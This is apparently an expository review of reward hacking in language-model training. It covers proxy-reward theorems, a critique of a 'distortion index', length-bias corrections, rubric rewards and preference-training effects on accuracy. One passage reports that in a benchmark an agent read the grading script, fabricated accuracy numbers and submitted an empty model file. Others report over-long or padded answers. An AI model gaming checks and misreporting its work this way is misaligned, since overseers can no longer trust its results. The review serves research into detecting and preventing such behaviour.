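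The loss from a partial reward depends heavily on the floor, as an example with two attributes shows. Let the attributes share a budget, $s_1 + s_2 \le 2$, and let true value be $2 - e^{-s_1} - e^{-s_2}$, so that each further drop in an attribute does more harm than the last. An even split is worth 1.26. If the proxy includes only $s_1$, the machine pushes $s_2$ to its floor. The result is then worth 0.86 with a floor of 0, −18 with a floor of −3, and −401 with a floor of −6.

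A loss like this can't happen in the website example, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present it as meeting the conditions of Theorem 2. A well-being of −7 uses as much of the budget as a well-being of 7, because the budget counts squares. Pushing well-being below zero therefore frees no resources, and true value ends at 14.1 however low the floor is.

### Whether text can get arbitrarily bad

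Most qualities of a written answer have a minimum. An answer can't have fewer than zero correct statements, and once nobody can read it, further loss of fluency doesn't matter. The losses in a single answer are therefore generally limited, but how bad the answer is when a quality omitted from the reward reaches its minimum depends on the request. For example, a dosage instruction with no factual accuracy may kill someone, while a poem may be excellent without any.

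Theorem 1 also depends on the budget. Without it, the machine would gain nothing by lowering an omitted attribute, because doing so would free no resources for the rewarded ones. The formula for the optimal model in RLHF contains no such budget, so whether Theorem 1 applies to language models depends on whether their qualities compete with one another, which experiments would have to test.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) find conditions under which a sufficiently capable agent does catastrophically badly by pursuing a fixed objective about outcomes, even when true reward always lies between −1 and 1. Random behaviour is safe under the same conditions, because doing that much damage takes skill. They are writing about systems far more capable than today's, and acknowledge that most known cases of machines exploiting their rewards have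 been benign and that designers can typically correct the objective.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also propose two remedies. One is to make the machine leave the omitted attributes unchanged. If the website starts at 4 on every attribute and must keep diversity and well-being at 4, it can raise revenue and engagement to 5.83 each. True value is then 19.7, close to the maximum of 20 and far above the 14.1 that the same proxy produces without the restriction. The KL penalty is a crude version of this remedy, since it discourages all kinds of change.

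The other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. At each stage the designer rewards whichever attributes would add the most true value for the resources they use, and revises the list as the world changes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this brings steady improvement if the machine wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for the designer to keep up. Their negative results apply only when the proxy is fixed and the machine optimises it to the end, so they don't cover a developer who stops early or regularly collects new ratings.

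### A theorem for reward models

The broadest claim comes from Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the designer wanted, and they call it "a structural equilibrium, not a correctable bug". They apply the multitask model to any AI system that developers optimise against an evaluation, whether through RLHF, DPO or some other method. Their main result rests on four axioms, which they think no alignment researcher could deny:

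- An answer has several qualities, $q_1$ to $q_N$.
- The evaluation reduces them to a smaller number, $K$.
- The system's behaviour responds to the evaluation.
- The system has a limited amount of effort, $B$, to divide among the qualities.

Effort $e_i$ produces quality $g_i(e_i)$, with diminishing returns. The designer's true value is $\sum_i w_i q_i$, where $w_i$ is the true weight of quality $i$. Wang and Huang then assume that the system behaves as if it were maximising a similar sum with different weights:

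$$\tilde{w}_i = \begin{cases} \lambda r_i + (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if quality } i \text{ is measured} \\ (1-\lambda) w_i & \text{if it is not.} \end{cases}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for quality $i$. The number λ, between 0 and 1, describes how far the system's behaviour depends on the reward rather than on aims it shares with the designer. They propose estimating λ by comparing the system's behaviour with and without an evaluation.

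Proposition 1 states that the system puts less effort into each unmeasured quality than the best possible division would, as long as both put some effort into every quality. In the best division, the last unit of effort adds the same true value wherever it goes, so $w_i g_i'(e_i)$ is equal for all qualities. The system instead equalises $\tilde{w}_i g_i'(e_i)$. The ratio $\tilde{w}_i / w_i$ is $1-\lambda$ for every unmeasured quality and higher for every measured one. If the system put at least as much effort into one unmeasured quality as the best division does, then to keep $\tilde{w}_i g_i'(e_i)$ equal it would have to put at least as much into the other unmeasured qualities too, and more into every measured one. The total would exceed $B$, which is impossible.

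The proof is sound, but it shows neglect rather than crowding out, because it compares the trained system with an ideal one and not with the system before training. Suppose the reference model that training starts from puts 10% of its effort into accuracy, the ideal is 33%, and training raises the figure to 20%. Proposition 1 still holds, even though training has doubled the share of effort spent on accuracy. Someone who thinks better ratings can fix the distortion could accept all of this.

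The fourth axiom is also a stronger assumption than it looks. Any computer has limited capacity, but the qualities of an answer don't necessarily compete for it. A language model does about as much computation to produce a word in a false sentence as in a true one. Wang and Huang draw all effort from one fixed total, which assumes that the qualities are substitutes, like the kitchen builder's hours in the 1991 model. They also assume that each kind of effort improves only one quality, which rules out complements. They say that reasoning that improves both accuracy and coherence would reduce the distortion without eliminating it, but they don't extend the proof to that case.

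### The distortion index

Wang and Huang define a distortion index, $D_i = \tilde{w}_i / w_i$, to predict which qualities training will inflate before anyone deploys the model. They claim that if all qualities respond to effort in the same way, a measured quality gets too much effort when its index is above 1 and too little when it is below 1. They attribute sycophancy to raters rewarding pleasing answers more than the designer values them, which puts the index for pleasing the user above 1.

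The claim is false. Take three qualities, each with a true weight of 1, and let λ = 0.5. Let $g(e) = 2\sqrt{e}$ for each, so the system divides its effort in proportion to the squares of the weights $\tilde{w}_i$.

| Quality | Reward | Distortion index | Best share of effort | Actual share of effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 10 | 5.5 | 33% | 95% |
| Politeness | 1.2 | 1.1 | 33% | 4% |
| Accuracy | none | 0.5 | 33% | 1% |

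Under the claim, politeness should get more than its best share because its index is above 1. It gets only about a ninth of that share, because the reward for length is so large that nearly all the effort goes to length. In this example, a quality needs an index above 3.25 to get more than its best share, and that threshold changes whenever any other reward does. The claim also fails for indexes below 1. With a reward of 0.9 for length and 0.1 for politeness, length has an index of only 0.95 but still gets 62% of the effort.

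Whether a quality gets too much or too little effort depends on how its index compares with the others. The quality with the highest index always gets too much, and the unmeasured ones, which share the lowest, always get too little. For qualities in between, the index alone doesn't determine the direction. A fixed threshold of 1 would also require rewards and true weights to be in the same units. A reward model's scores reflect only the odds of winning a comparison, so there is no natural way to convert between them and what a designer cares about.

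The index is also harder to calculate than it sounds. Wang and Huang point out that a reward model, unlike a human boss, can be inspected, so one can use calculus to find its sensitivity to each quality. But a reward model takes text as input and has no separate input for accuracy that could be varied. Someone would have to write pairs of answers that differ only in accuracy. Wang and Huang's alternative for closed models, changing the answers and observing how the score changes, has the same difficulty.

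The software in *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) calculates a "distortion index" for reward models, but despite its name, the index measures how well a set of test questions covers each quality. Nadaf describes a good experiment but leaves it for future work. Researchers would deliberately leave one quality out of a reward model's evaluation, use the index to predict which quality is at risk, train a language model against that reward model, and see which quality deteriorates.

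### One score for many qualities

Wang and Huang argue that the distortion remains even if a single evaluator reads the whole answer and gives it an overall mark, because one score is one dimension ($K = 1$) and can control only one of the $N$ directions that matter.

That reply confuses the number of scores an evaluator reports with the number of qualities that affect those scores. In their own model, true value is a single number, the weighted sum of every quality. A system rewarded with that sum would divide its effort perfectly, even though $K$ is 1. The same is true of the four-attribute website when its proxy is the total of all four attributes. Proposition 1 therefore requires, in addition to the second axiom, that some quality have no effect on the score.

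Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain the difficulty better in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*. Their "Proxy Compression Hypothesis" starts from the fact that an evaluator may give the same score to answers of very different quality, such as a valid proof and a fabricated one. Strong optimisation then finds whichever answer is easier to produce. This argument applies only if the evaluator can't tell the two proofs apart, however many numbers it reports.

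Even an evaluator that takes everything into account may weight things wrongly. Sven Neth, the philosopher who wrote *Against Proxy Optimization*, criticised Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell for considering only proxies that leave out some attributes entirely. Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) responded in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* by studying proxies that rise with every attribute people care about. They proved that when the attributes have limits, there is always some proxy of this kind that leads to the least valuable efficient state, meaning the worst of the states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. For example, an AI running a restaurant might have an objective that counts both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction, and still sacrifice satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

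If the website's proxy includes all four attributes but counts advertising revenue ten times as heavily as each of the others, revenue ends at 9.85 and the others at 0.99 each. True value is then 12.8, compared with 14.1 when the proxy left out two attributes and weighted the other two equally. Adding qualities to a reward can therefore be worse than omitting them, if the weights are bad enough. Cross and colleagues stress that they have shown only that harmful proxies exist, not that training is likely to produce one.

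*Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how adding several rewards together with fixed weights can steer training toward the qualities that are easier to improve, even when each reward is meaningful. If a model can improve its formatting quickly but its accuracy only slowly, improving the formatting is the fastest way to raise the total reward. This gives some practical support to the view that partial rewards distort training, but leaves open whether better ways of combining rewards would solve the problem.

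### Whether tools make the problem worse

Many language models now work as agents that search the web, run code and edit files. Wang and Huang argue that this makes distortion steadily worse. Each tool brings at least one quality of its own, namely whether the agent uses it correctly, and some pairs of tools bring another, such as whether the agent feeds the output of one properly into the other. If a fraction α of pairs interact in this way, an agent with $T$ tools has

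$$N \ge T + \alpha\,\frac{T(T-1)}{2}$$

qualities. With α = 0.1, that is at least 14.5 for 10 tools and 595 for 100. Suppose developers can afford to check two qualities per tool. They can cover everything at the minimum for 10 tools, but only about a third of it for 100. Wang and Huang prove that coverage tends to zero unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools.

The arithmetic is correct, but it doesn't imply that distortion must grow. The count gives trivial and vital interactions equal weight, so coverage could fall while developers still checked everything important. One test of the finished work can also catch errors from many interactions at once. Wang and Huang rely on Proposition 1 to show that distortion grows as coverage falls, but that proposition shows only that some distortion exists whenever a quality goes unmeasured. Their claim is best read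 as a prediction, which they suggest testing by giving the same base model more tools and seeing whether the qualities nobody evaluates get worse.

No published experiment has done quite that. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) comes close, using agents that research questions online. An agent rewarded only for its format and final answer tended to overuse its tools once it was given a larger set of them, and it repeatedly queried web search when it should have been reading what it had found. The rewards didn't cover sensible tool use, so this fits the prediction. But the questions' subject matter changed along with the tools, and either change could have caused this behavior.

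In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) tested 13 models on office-style computing tasks with opportunities to cheat. In one task, the agent had to train a small prediction model and report its accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained by reinforcement learning without the usual worked examples, read the checking script and found that it checked only whether the report contained numbers and a model file existed. The agent then invented plausible numbers and submitted an empty file. Overall, DeepSeek-R1-Zero cheated in 13.9% of runs, compared with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model but learned mainly from examples. The two models also differ in the rest of their later training, so the comparison only suggests that reinforcement learning caused the gap.

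Thaman kept the set of tools the same and varied the number of steps in a task. Cheating was rare in tasks of one or two steps, rose moderately up to four, jumped at five and then levelled off. If cheating tracked the number of interactions, it would have kept rising more and more steeply. Thaman's simpler explanation for the jump is that the fifth step was the first one that the graders judged by criteria the agent couldn't see, so the agent could no longer check its own work.

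Some simple precautions, such as protecting the grading files and verifying each step, cut the average rate of cheating from 6.5% to 0.8%. The agents still completed about as many tasks (82.8%, down from 83.2%). Thaman expects such precautions to become less effective as models get better at finding subtler ways to cheat.

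## The case that the distortion is a correctable error

Thaman's precautions stopped most of the cheating, and the agents still got about as much done. Many people who build reward models expect similar repairs to fix other distortions. Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, describe the problem as one of "inductive biases", features such as length, flattery and bold type that have nothing to do with quality but tend to accompany the answers raters choose. The reward model gives these features too much weight, and developers can correct this once they know which feature is at fault. Other qualities, such as the truth of every claim in a long answer, get no weight because checking them is too slow or too expensive, but better tools may change that.

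Wang and Huang prove that some distortion remains as long as some quality goes unmeasured. People who think the distortion is correctable can accept this result, because they only need to show that repairs can make the remaining distortion small.

### Separating length from quality

An early repair of this kind was *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024). A reward model normally ends in a single layer, called a head, which turns the network's internal features into a score. ODIN has two heads, one giving a quality score $r_Q$ and the other a length score $r_L$. Training imposes three requirements on them:

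- The sum $r_Q + r_L$ has to predict the raters' choices through the Bradley-Terry formula.
- A penalty of $|\rho(r_Q, L)| - \rho(r_L, L)$, where ρ is correlation and $L$ is the answer's length, pushes the length score to follow length and the quality score to be unrelated to it.
- A second penalty keeps the weights of the two heads at right angles, so that they draw on different features.

The developers then discard the length head and train the language model on $r_Q$ alone, so the reward should no longer include the part of the raters' choices that length explains.

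ODIN's quality score, fitted to about 22,000 human comparisons, had a correlation with length of −0.03 across all answers. It predicted raters' choices on new pairs 69.2% of the time, against 70.1% for a standard reward model. But between two answers to the same question, it still favoured the longer one more often than raters did. The score matched raters' choices 82% of the time when they had chosen the longer answer and 45% of the time when they had chosen the shorter one. Raters chose the longer answer in 66% of pairs, so these figures imply that ODIN ranked it higher in about 73%. The same calculation gives 78% for the standard model, so by this measure ODIN removed a bit less than half of the excess over the raters' 66%.

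Eight students compared answers of similar length and preferred those from language models trained with ODIN to those from models trained with a standard reward model and a length penalty. Accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 32.7% to about 34.6% with ODIN, but it also rose to about 33.8% with the standard reward model, and scores on three other tests of knowledge and reasoning barely changed with either. The correction did not visibly reduce accuracy, but the standard reward model had caused little loss of accuracy to correct.

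Li, Cheng and colleagues extend the idea to any feature that someone can label. A small classifier uses the reward model's internal features to predict which of two answers is, for example, longer or more flattering, and training penalises the reward model for features that help the classifier. This also catches relationships that a correlation would miss. In one test, they added false labels to the training data so that 0.7% of pairs ranked an answer in bold above an identical plain one. These few labels were enough to make a standard reward model prefer bold answers 89% of the time, while the corrected model preferred them 51% of the time, close to the 50% expected without bias.

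They also report both preference and accuracy for a language model trained against a reward model corrected for length. Starting from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, the trained model won 54.3% of comparisons with the baseline and wrote shorter answers. Its accuracy changed as follows:

| | Average of nine tests | Trivia questions | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 62.8% | 32.6% | 66.5% |
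| After training with a standard reward model | 63.3% | 49.0% | 53.9% |
| After training with the corrected one | 66.2% | 55.9% | 62.0% |

The corrected reward did better on all three columns, but reading comprehension ended below its starting point. It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from removing length bias, because the correlation between score and length fell only from 0.53 to 0.47.

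### Changing how length counts

Other methods leave the reward model alone and adjust its scores during training. The obvious adjustment is to subtract a length penalty, but a model can then raise its reward by writing very short answers, however bad they are. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) tried penalties of several sizes in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, and each time the answers shrank rapidly and their quality collapsed.

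Their alternative, group relative reward rescaling, multiplies instead of subtracting. The model writes a group of answers to each prompt. An answer with reward $R$ and length $\ell$, in a group whose average length is $\bar{\ell}$, gets the rescaled reward

$$\hat{R} = \frac{R}{1 + \alpha\,\ell/\bar{\ell}}.$$

An answer with a reward of zero stays at zero however short it is, so the model gains nothing from brevity alone. Comparing each answer's length with that of its own group also avoids penalizing the model when a prompt needs long answers. The training algorithm then makes an answer more likely if its rescaled reward is above the group's average and less likely if it is below.

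The strongest result for the correctable-error view comes from applying this method to Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba. In Arena-Hard-Auto and AlpacaEval, an AI judge compares models' answers to a set of chat requests. Lengths are in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write.

| | Arena-Hard-Auto score | Length | AlpacaEval score | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 77.2 | 1,171 | 50.2 | 778 |
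| Standard training | 90.6 | 2,343 | 53.5 | 1,670 |
| Training with rescaled rewards | 92.8 | 1,178 | 55.8 | 765 |

Standard training doubled the length of the answers. Rescaling removed almost all of that growth and still produced higher scores. Only the AlpacaEval score adjusts for length. With the smaller Qwen3-4B, standard training raised the Arena-Hard-Auto score from 66.6 to 85.8 but lowered the AlpacaEval score from 40.1 to 33.9, so the Arena-Hard-Auto judge was probably rewarding length. Rescaling raised both scores for Qwen3-4B.

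Li, Lou and colleagues report accuracy for mathematics but not for these chat models. On a 2024 American competition, a 7-billion-parameter model improved from 52.4% to 60.1% correct while using 40% fewer tokens. With standard training, it reached only 57.1%.

In September 2026, Weng, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude*, pointed out a flaw. Because rescaling happens before the algorithm compares answers, it can make a good answer less likely and a poor one more likely. Their method first compares answers on quality alone. It then gives a bonus only to answers that are above average in quality and also shorter than the average of those good answers. An answer's push $A$, meaning its reward minus the group's average, becomes

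$$\tilde{A} = A + \lambda h.$$

The number $h$ runs from 0 to 1 and reaches 1 when the answer is half the length of the average good one. The strength λ is larger when the good answers are close in quality, since choosing the shorter one then loses little. Neither term can change the sign of the push.

Here is how the two methods treat four answers with made-up rewards:

| Answer | Reward | Length | Push from quality alone | Push after rescaling, α = 0.3 | Push with quality first |
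|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.80 | 1,500 | +0.070 | −0.016 | +0.070 |
| B | 0.76 | 600 | +0.030 | +0.076 | +0.071 |
| C | 0.72 | 500 | −0.010 | +0.058 | −0.010 |
| D | 0.64 | 1,400 | −0.090 | −0.117 | −0.090 |

Rescaling discourages the best answer, A, because it is long, and encourages the below-average answer, C, because it is short. The newer method changes only B. The good answers, A and B, average 1,050 tokens, so B is 43% shorter than that average and $h$ is 0.86. With Weng and colleagues' settings, λ is 0.048 and the bonus is 0.041.

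They trained two models on 13,000 open-ended prompts. When their method made answers about 30% shorter than those from training without length control, it kept 98% to 102% of the average gain in quality, while rescaling kept 70% to 76%. The reversals caused part of rescaling's loss. When they cancelled only the reversed pushes, rescaling on the smaller model kept 87% of the gain instead of 76%, at nearly the same length.

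However, that comparison doesn't overturn the Qwen3-8B result. The comparison used α = 0.3, but Li, Lou and colleagues list 0.00133 for their chat models, and at that value no push in the table would change direction. Such a small α can still restrain length in their setup because their algorithm divides each push by the spread of rewards in the group, which magnifies small differences when the answers score almost alike. Weng and colleagues left that division out.

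Both methods correct only length, so the choice of quality reward still determines what else improves. With an ordinary reward model and no length control, Weng and colleagues raised Qwen3-4B's creative writing score from 16.5 to 48.2, but its score on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, fell from 29.2 to 26.9. When they used a rubric as the reward, the IFBench score rose to 33.1, but the creative writing score rose only to 28.9.

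### Adding the missing measures

If a reward omits a quality, the direct remedy is to measure that quality, as automated checkers already do for correctness in mathematics and programming. But *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) notes that these checkers cover only the final answer, not the reasoning behind it. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) addresses this gap by adding a factuality score for each reasoning step.

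Checking only final answers also leaves the factual claims in longer prose unchecked. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) found support for 55.0% of the claims in long answers by DeepSeek-V3 but only 44.7% for DeepSeek-R1, its counterpart trained to reason. They suspect that training aimed at mathematics and code had left out factual accuracy, and they built a reward for it. Their software splits an answer into claims, searches the web for evidence and uses a language model to judge whether the evidence supports each claim. This used to take about two minutes per answer, which was too slow for training. They cut it to under five seconds, which made factual accuracy practical to reward.

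If $F$ of an answer's $T$ claims have support, the full reward is

$$\frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda \log(1+F) + \mu \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{better than the starting model's answer}].$$

The first term rewards accuracy and the second rewards detail. For the third, a language model judges whether the answer as a whole, including its relevance, beats the one the starting model gave. Chen and colleagues tried several combinations:

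| Terms in the reward | Claims with support | Supported claims per answer | Win rate against starting model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, with a large weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

Rewarding accuracy alone made the answers more accurate but less helpful. Rewarding detail as well made this worse, because the model padded its answers with true statements that had little to do with the question. In an early run, when asked who Leon Wildes was, the model replied that he was an immigration attorney and then recited facts about immigration law. Adding relevance to the reward solved the problem but made the answers slightly less accurate. This supports the view that developers can find a missing quality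 and add it. The last row shows that the weights still matter when the reward includes all three qualities.

Reinforcement learning added about 12 of the 23 points gained in the accuracy-and-relevance row, since fine-tuning on example answers had already raised the share of supported claims from 45.0% to 55.9%. AI systems did all the judging because checking a long answer by hand costs about four dollars. The reward also counts a trivial supported claim as much as a vital one. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) partly addresses this with a checklist of facts that a good answer should include. But it draws the checklist from what the starting model already knows, which leaves out important facts that the model never learned.

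Rubrics can cover more qualities at once. An AI judge marks an answer on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share of the criteria that the answer meets. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with asking a judge for one overall mark in medicine and science. Rubrics did better by up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by doctors, and by up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions with known answers.

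Rubrics have gaps too. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical questions with rubrics and a reliable AI judge. Three stronger AI judges then compared it with the original model. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and less than 9% rewarded it for being correct or for leaving something out.

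Training with a better judge instead of a cheaper, less reliable one reduced the drop in overall quality from 2.26 points to 0.95 on the medical questions and from 1.65 to 0.31 on the science questions. These figures come from single training runs and AI judges, but they suggest that much of the drop came from grading errors, such as giving full credit to answers that met only half of a two-part criterion. The rest seems to come from the rubrics, and Mahmoud and colleagues doubt that it will be easy to fix, because listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing all the ways it could mislead.

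Developers are working on both problems. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) has a program verify the criteria that have definite answers and leaves only the vaguer ones to an AI judge. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faulty rubrics before training begins, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises them during training in response to the model's errors.

### What a correction has to show

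A reward model that predicts old comparisons well may still fail on the answers that training produces, so the first step is to show that the true value of the trained model's own answers rises. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), whose method hides a random part of the rubric at each training step, describes a practical test. Every 20 steps, the judge used in training and a stronger judge from a different model family both grade the model's answers to unfamiliar kinds of prompts. If the first judge's marks rise while the second's fall, the model has learned to exploit the training judge. But both judges use the same rubric, so this test can't detect damage to a quality that the rubric omits.

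The second requirement is to show that the improvement makes no other quality worse. This means testing qualities outside the reward and comparing the results with the model's before training, because an average or a comparison with an uncorrected run can hide a loss. On GLM-4.7-Flash, the larger of the two models that Weng and colleagues trained, their method kept 98.4% of the average gain in quality. But the model's IFBench score fell from 53.0 before training to 39.0 with their method, about one point below the 40.1 it reached without length control.

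## When one quality falls as another is rewarded

A teacher who earns a bonus for test scores cuts back on other teaching because their energy is limited. A language model has no wage, no dislike of work and no fear of an uncertain income. If rewarding one quality of its answers lowers another, the trade-off must have a different cause.

One quality may fall as another is rewarded because an answer has limited length. A 200-word answer can't list every side effect of a drug and also explain how each one arises. But the length isn't fixed, and a model rewarded for detail can write longer answers, though it may then make more mistakes. The network's limited capacity may be another cause. Different tasks share the same weights, which probably explains the "alignment tax" that Ouyang and colleagues found, but we can't predict from this which quality will suffer.

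Even a network with unlimited capacity would start from a reference model that gives some answers more often than others, and the KL penalty grows as the network shifts towards the rare ones. If the reference model's polished answers are wrong more often than its unpolished ones, the change that raises polish with the smallest KL penalty also lowers accuracy.

### A cost matrix without effort

Describe each answer to a prompt by a list of scores $q$, one for each quality. Suppose that under the reference model these scores follow a normal distribution with mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The diagonal entries of Σ measure how much each quality varies from answer to answer, and the other entries measure how pairs of qualities vary together. Suppose also that the reward is linear, $g^\top q$, where $g$ lists the weight on each quality. The optimal model multiplies the reference model's probabilities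 by $e^{r/\beta}$, so

$$\pi^*(q) \propto \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}(q-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(q-\mu) + \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,g^\top q\right).$$

Completing the square gives another normal distribution, with the same covariance Σ and the mean

$$\mu + \frac{\Sigma g}{\beta}.$$

Lamparth and colleagues use this result to build their theoretical examples. Training shifts the average scores by Σg/β, so if the reward covers only one quality, the average score for every other quality shifts in proportion to its covariance with the rewarded one.

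The same result also provides the missing counterpart to the teacher's costs. If two normal distributions have the same covariance and their means differ by $d$, the KL divergence between them is $\tfrac{1}{2}d^\top\Sigma^{-1}d$. Apart from a constant, training therefore maximises

$$g^\top d - \tfrac{1}{2}\,d^\top\left(\beta\Sigma^{-1}\right)d.$$

This has the same form as the teacher's problem. The weights $g$ correspond to the pay per unit of each task, $d$ to the effort, and $\beta\Sigma^{-1}$ to the matrix of second derivatives of the cost, with entries $C_{11}$, $C_{12}$ and $C_{22}$. With two qualities, $C_{12}$ has the opposite sign to their covariance, so qualities that seldom occur together in the reference model's answers are substitutes, and those that usually occur together are complements.

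In the economic model, each extra unit of the measured task changes the unmeasured one by $-C_{12}/C_{22}$. Here that ratio equals $\Sigma_{12}/\Sigma_{11}$, the slope of the line that best predicts accuracy from polish. A developer could estimate this slope before training by sampling many answers to the same prompt and scoring each for both qualities. The developer chooses β, whereas a school can't choose how tiring its teachers find their work. But β multiplies every entry of $C$ equally, so it changes how far the qualities move but not the ratio between them.

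Let polish and accuracy each have a variance of 1, and let β = 1. The changes below are in standard deviations.

| Correlation | Reward weight on polish | Reward weight on accuracy | Change in polish | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.3 | 1 | 0 | +1.00 | −0.30 |
| −0.3 | 1 | 0.3 | +0.91 | 0 |
| −0.3 | 1 | 1 | +0.70 | +0.70 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | +1.00 | 0 |
| +0.3 | 1 | 0 | +1.00 | +0.30 |

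When the correlation between polish and accuracy is −0.3, rewarding only polish crowds out accuracy, which falls by 0.3 for each unit that polish rises. A designer who values the two equally still has a net gain of 0.7, and would lose only if they valued accuracy more than about 3.3 times as much as polish. If the correlation is positive, accuracy rises with polish even though it isn't rewarded.

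Accuracy stops falling once its weight reaches 0.3, less than a third of the weight on polish. Raters who miss many errors may still catch enough to prevent crowding out. The stronger the negative correlation, the more weight accuracy needs.

### Where the simple case fails

Lamparth and colleagues state that they don't intend their constructions as empirical models of RLHF. Accuracy has a ceiling, which a normal distribution doesn't, and real reward models aren't linear functions of a few well-defined qualities. The calculation also leaves out any damage from sharing weights between tasks.

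The most serious problem is that the covariance in the normal case never changes, however strong the optimisation. For other distributions it can. Write $t = 1/\beta$, so that a larger $t$ means stronger optimisation. Differentiating the formula for the optimal model gives

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_t[\text{accuracy}] = \mathrm{Cov}_t(\text{accuracy},\, r).$$

The covariance on the right is taken under the model optimised to strength $t$. It equals the covariance under the reference model at the start of optimisation, but may differ from it as $t$ increases.

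Suppose 45% of the reference model's answers are plain and half of those are right, 54% are polished and 80% of those are right, and 1% are slick and only 20% of those are right. Plain answers earn no points, polished ones earn one, and slick ones earn two. In the reference model, accuracy is 66% and is positively correlated with reward. With β = 1, accuracy rises to 71%. With β = 0.25 it drops to 50%, and with β = 0.1 it drops to 20%, because almost every answer is slick. Slick answers were too rare in the reference model to affect the correlation much, so a developer who measured it there would have expected accuracy to keep rising.

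### Accuracy after preference training

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) provided the best-known early evidence, in *FLAME*, that training for helpfulness can increase false statements. They fine-tuned Llama-2 70B, a pretrained model from Meta, on 3,200 instructions with human-written answers. They then applied DPO, using the fine-tuned model to judge which of its own answers followed instructions better. They measured accuracy with a program that split each answer into claims and checked them. The win rates come from an AI judge that compared each model with the one trained by DPO for helpfulness alone.

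| | Claims correct in biographies | Right and wrong claims per biography | Claims correct on AlpacaEval's factual requests | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 53.1% | 15.3 and 13.5 | not measured | not measured |
| After fine-tuning on example answers | 44.7% | 21.1 and 26.8 | 38.6% | 27.1% |
| DPO for helpfulness | 42.3% | 24.6 and 35.0 | 41.6% | 50.0% |
| DPO for accuracy | 47.1% | 19.8 and 23.9 | 48.2% | 40.8% |
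| DPO for both | 44.9% | 23.7 and 30.3 | 45.0% | 51.7% |

The accuracy of biographies fell 10.8 points after pretraining, with 8.4 lost during fine-tuning on example answers and only 2.4 during preference training. The biographies also got about 22% longer. On average, DPO for helpfulness added 3.5 right claims and 8.2 wrong ones. The model probably knew little about the actress Marianne McAndrew, but it produced a detailed biography of her with many errors.

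On AlpacaEval's factual requests, the same training added 6.2 correct claims and 5.6 wrong ones. The ratio of correct to wrong was higher among these added claims than in the model's earlier output, so its accuracy rose. The effect of writing more on accuracy therefore depended on how reliable the extra claims were.

Adding accuracy to the reward kept the accuracy of biographies at 44.9%, almost the same as before DPO, without lowering the win rate. This resembles the second row of the polish table, where a modest reward for accuracy is enough to stop accuracy from falling.

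Rewarding accuracy alone also raised the win rate, from 27.1% to 40.8%, which suggests that accuracy and helpfulness improved together in this model. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues found instead that rewarding accuracy alone made their model's answers less helpful. The two studies used different judges and training methods, but they also started from different models. Llama-2 after training on 3,200 examples was a crude assistant with plenty of room to improve at both.

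A smaller experiment by Lin and colleagues shows that rewarding accurate text doesn't necessarily make a model more accurate. They let a 7-billion-parameter model look things up while it wrote biographies, then used DPO to train it to prefer those biographies to ones it wrote unaided. The researched biographies were 55.4% correct, but the accuracy of the model's unaided biographies fell from 35.7% before DPO to 23.5% after. Lin and colleagues think the training pushed the model to state details it didn't know. When they instead trained the model on rankings of its unaided biographies, its accuracy was 41.6%, compared with 37.9% from fine-tuning alone.

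More recent results are mixed. In 2026, Lamparth and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against an ordinary reward model, in four runs with different random seeds. Its accuracy on open-ended trivia questions stayed at about 56%, and the confidence it expressed stayed at about 80%. A measure of how well that confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, stayed at about 0.72. This is some evidence that preference training needn't damage calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, although a model can separate right from wrong well and still be too confident overall. Meta had already put this model through preference training, so any harm could have happened before these runs.

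The standard reward model that Li, Cheng and colleagues tested in 2025 greatly improved accuracy on trivia and greatly reduced it on reading comprehension. Large changes in both directions are hard to reconcile with a general rule that rewarding preferences lowers accuracy. They fit better with a correlation between preference and accuracy that varies by task, or with side effects of sharing weights.

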